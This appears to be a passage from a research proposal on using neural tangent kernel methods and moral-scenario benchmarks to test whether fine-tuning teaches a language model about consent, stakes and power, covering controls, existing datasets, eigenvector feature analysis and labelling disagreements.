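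A high correlation between predicted and actual changes could reflect topic alone. If training on medical requests makes the assistant warier of everything related to health, a kernel that follows only topic will predict much of the variation. A better test uses the difference within each held-out contrast pair, the change without consent minus the change with it, because subtracting cancels the effects of topic and style. If the kernel predicts these differences, and does so better than embeddings and activations do, it has captured something about consent that affects training.

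Repeating the training with different random seeds would measure how much the gaps vary by chance. Training on the same texts and the same two replies, but with the consent labels shuffled within each topic, would check for side effects of fine-tuning, because the model couldn't learn about consent from the shuffled labels. If the gaps on other topics grew just as much as after the original training, something other than learning about consent would have to be responsible.

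The size of the change matters as well as its direction. If a kernel ranked the topics correctly but predicted twice the actual gap, a developer could still use it to choose which topics to add to the training data, but not to decide whether the assistant was safe enough to handle savings.

### Existing scenario sets

Every set of scenarios considered here would need changes, although several have useful parts. Pan and colleagues (2023) built MACHIAVELLI from text adventure games and labelled the scenes for power-seeking and several kinds of harm. Its scenes vary far more than those in a designed experiment, but scenes in which a character seizes power usually also differ from the others in plot, setting and vocabulary. MACHIAVELLI would therefore be better for testing a finding than for making the first measurement.

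Moral Stories (Emelin et al., 2021) pairs a moral and an immoral action in the same situation, which controls well for topic. But this test needs the situation to vary instead, so that the same action is right in one and wrong in another. MoCa (Nie et al., 2023) collects stories from cognitive science experiments and labels factors that affect people's judgments, such as whether a harm was avoidable.

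*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) introduces OffTheRails, in which a language model first writes the causal structure of a dilemma and then fills in its versions. The versions differ in whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether someone acts or fails to act. The procedure could be adapted to vary stakes, consent and power instead. People have to check only the causal structure, so it could cover many topics with little human work.

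*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses short rated descriptions of wrongs, including one about power in which a man stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people. Each describes a different event, so a researcher testing for power would have to write a matched version in which the man doesn't have this control. The pairs by Liga and colleagues include consent, but they are phrases for a model to judge rather than decisions for an assistant to make.

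*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) provides the closest match for stakes. It tests nine models in three simulated jobs, which involve a chemical spill, a sales call and a question about data privacy. Each scenario has five levels of stakes and five paraphrases that keep every moral feature and number the same. In the sales call, an elderly customer who seems confused is offered an upgrade that costs anything from a trivial fee to half a monthly pension. In some versions, everyone affected and everyone in authority favors the same choice. Three topics are too few for the label-shuffling test, and permission changes along with other features, but new topics could follow the same design.

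### Reading features from the kernel's eigenvectors

The regression can find only features that the researcher has named. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) starts from the kernel instead. Each of the kernel's eigenvectors gives every text a number, and Lin treats each eigenvector as a candidate feature. To interpret one, the researcher reads the texts with the highest numbers or checks whether the numbers follow a known property. Applied to the 512 scenarios, this method might show that the kernel groups them by a feature nobody had labelled, such as whether anyone is keeping a secret.

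Lin first tried the method on a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents numbers as waves. The largest eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56. The first block matched the waves for the two separate inputs, and the second matched those for their sum and difference. The second block's overlap with the waves for the sum was 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

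The first block was present before any training, because the kernel is large when two problems share an input number, which is a similarity of surface form. The match with the sum, which the network needs for the answer, was small at first and grew fastest around the time the network began to solve new problems. If language models behave the same way, a kernel might start to follow consent only after the model had learned to use consent.

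Lin then applied the method to the language model Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 extracts from simple children's stories. The candidates were the top 25 eigenvectors at each of 18 layers, calculated from one weight matrix per layer. For each grammatical property of the next word, Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the extracts and tested it on the other half. The AUC was 0.994 for nouns and 0.758 for determiners such as "the". For 13 of the 14 properties, the eigenvectors did better than the main directions of variation in the activations.

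These properties describe the word the model is about to produce, and the gradients come from predicting that word. Consent is a fact about the situation that may affect the reply only indirectly, so it should be harder to find. Lin notes that the results are correlations and do not show that changing an eigenvector's direction would change the model's behavior.

Lin's paper leaves larger models and richer texts to future work. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied a related method to a model with 4 billion parameters. It split the Hessian-corrected loss gradients of 5,000 training examples into 500 components, each shared by a group of examples. The clearest components corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic, correcting grammar and answering yes or no, rather than to subjects such as science or history. Only 43 of the 500 groups had an average cosine similarity above 0.1.

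One of Rosser's components covers replies that ask the user for missing input, which is close to what the father's assistant needs. Moving the parameters one way along this component lowered the rate of such replies from 50% to 0%, but moving them the other way raised it only to 55%. This is evidence that a gradient component can control whether a model stops to ask. However, the missing input was the text of a task rather than anyone's permission.

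Checking only the largest eigenvectors may also miss a weak moral feature. *Spectral Reach* reports that learning moves from a kernel's dominant eigenvectors toward weaker ones during training, and that larger models reach weaker ones than smaller models do. So a consent feature missing from the top 25 eigenvectors could still affect a long training run.

### Which features should count

The test requires someone to decide which differences are moral and which reply is right. This is easy for some scenarios, such as a secret transfer of all the father's savings. It is harder if he is unconscious and needs a new drug at once. His lack of consent may then matter less than the danger he is in, and people disagree about how much less. One version of the sales call used by Libert and colleagues is also hard to judge, because a person responsible for the elderly customer requests the upgrade. Some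 raters might accept this as permission, while others might see it as power exercised over the customer.

Removing disputed scenarios makes the labels more reliable but limits the test to cases where an assistant is least likely to need help. Libert and colleagues avoid part of the problem by raising the stakes along a single scale and keeping everything else fixed. As the stakes rise, a model's decision should change in only one direction or stay the same, whatever moral view it follows. They don't apply this rule to trade-offs between different features, because people disagree about how much weight each feature should get. A kernel study could keep disputed scenarios in a separate set and compare its similarities with the judgments of different groups of raters. This could show which group's view of consent the kernel resembles, which isn't possible with a single set of labels.

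Written scenarios also differ from situations in which an assistant has real power. A model can read about a daughter who controls her father's money without having access to the account. Even with simulated access, Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone could change how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points at the same level of stakes. A kernel measured on one wording may therefore reflect that wording more than the situation. Some scenarios should give the assistant tools and require it to act, though a model might still behave differently with a real bank account.

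Long training may also change the kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small language model on 1,024 film reviews aligned its kernel more closely with the labels. Training on contrast pairs might similarly align the kernel more closely with consent, while a long run on unrelated tasks might weaken that alignment. Researchers can check by repeating the measurement on the same scenarios at several checkpoints. At about an hour per checkpoint, this would take little time compared with the training itself.
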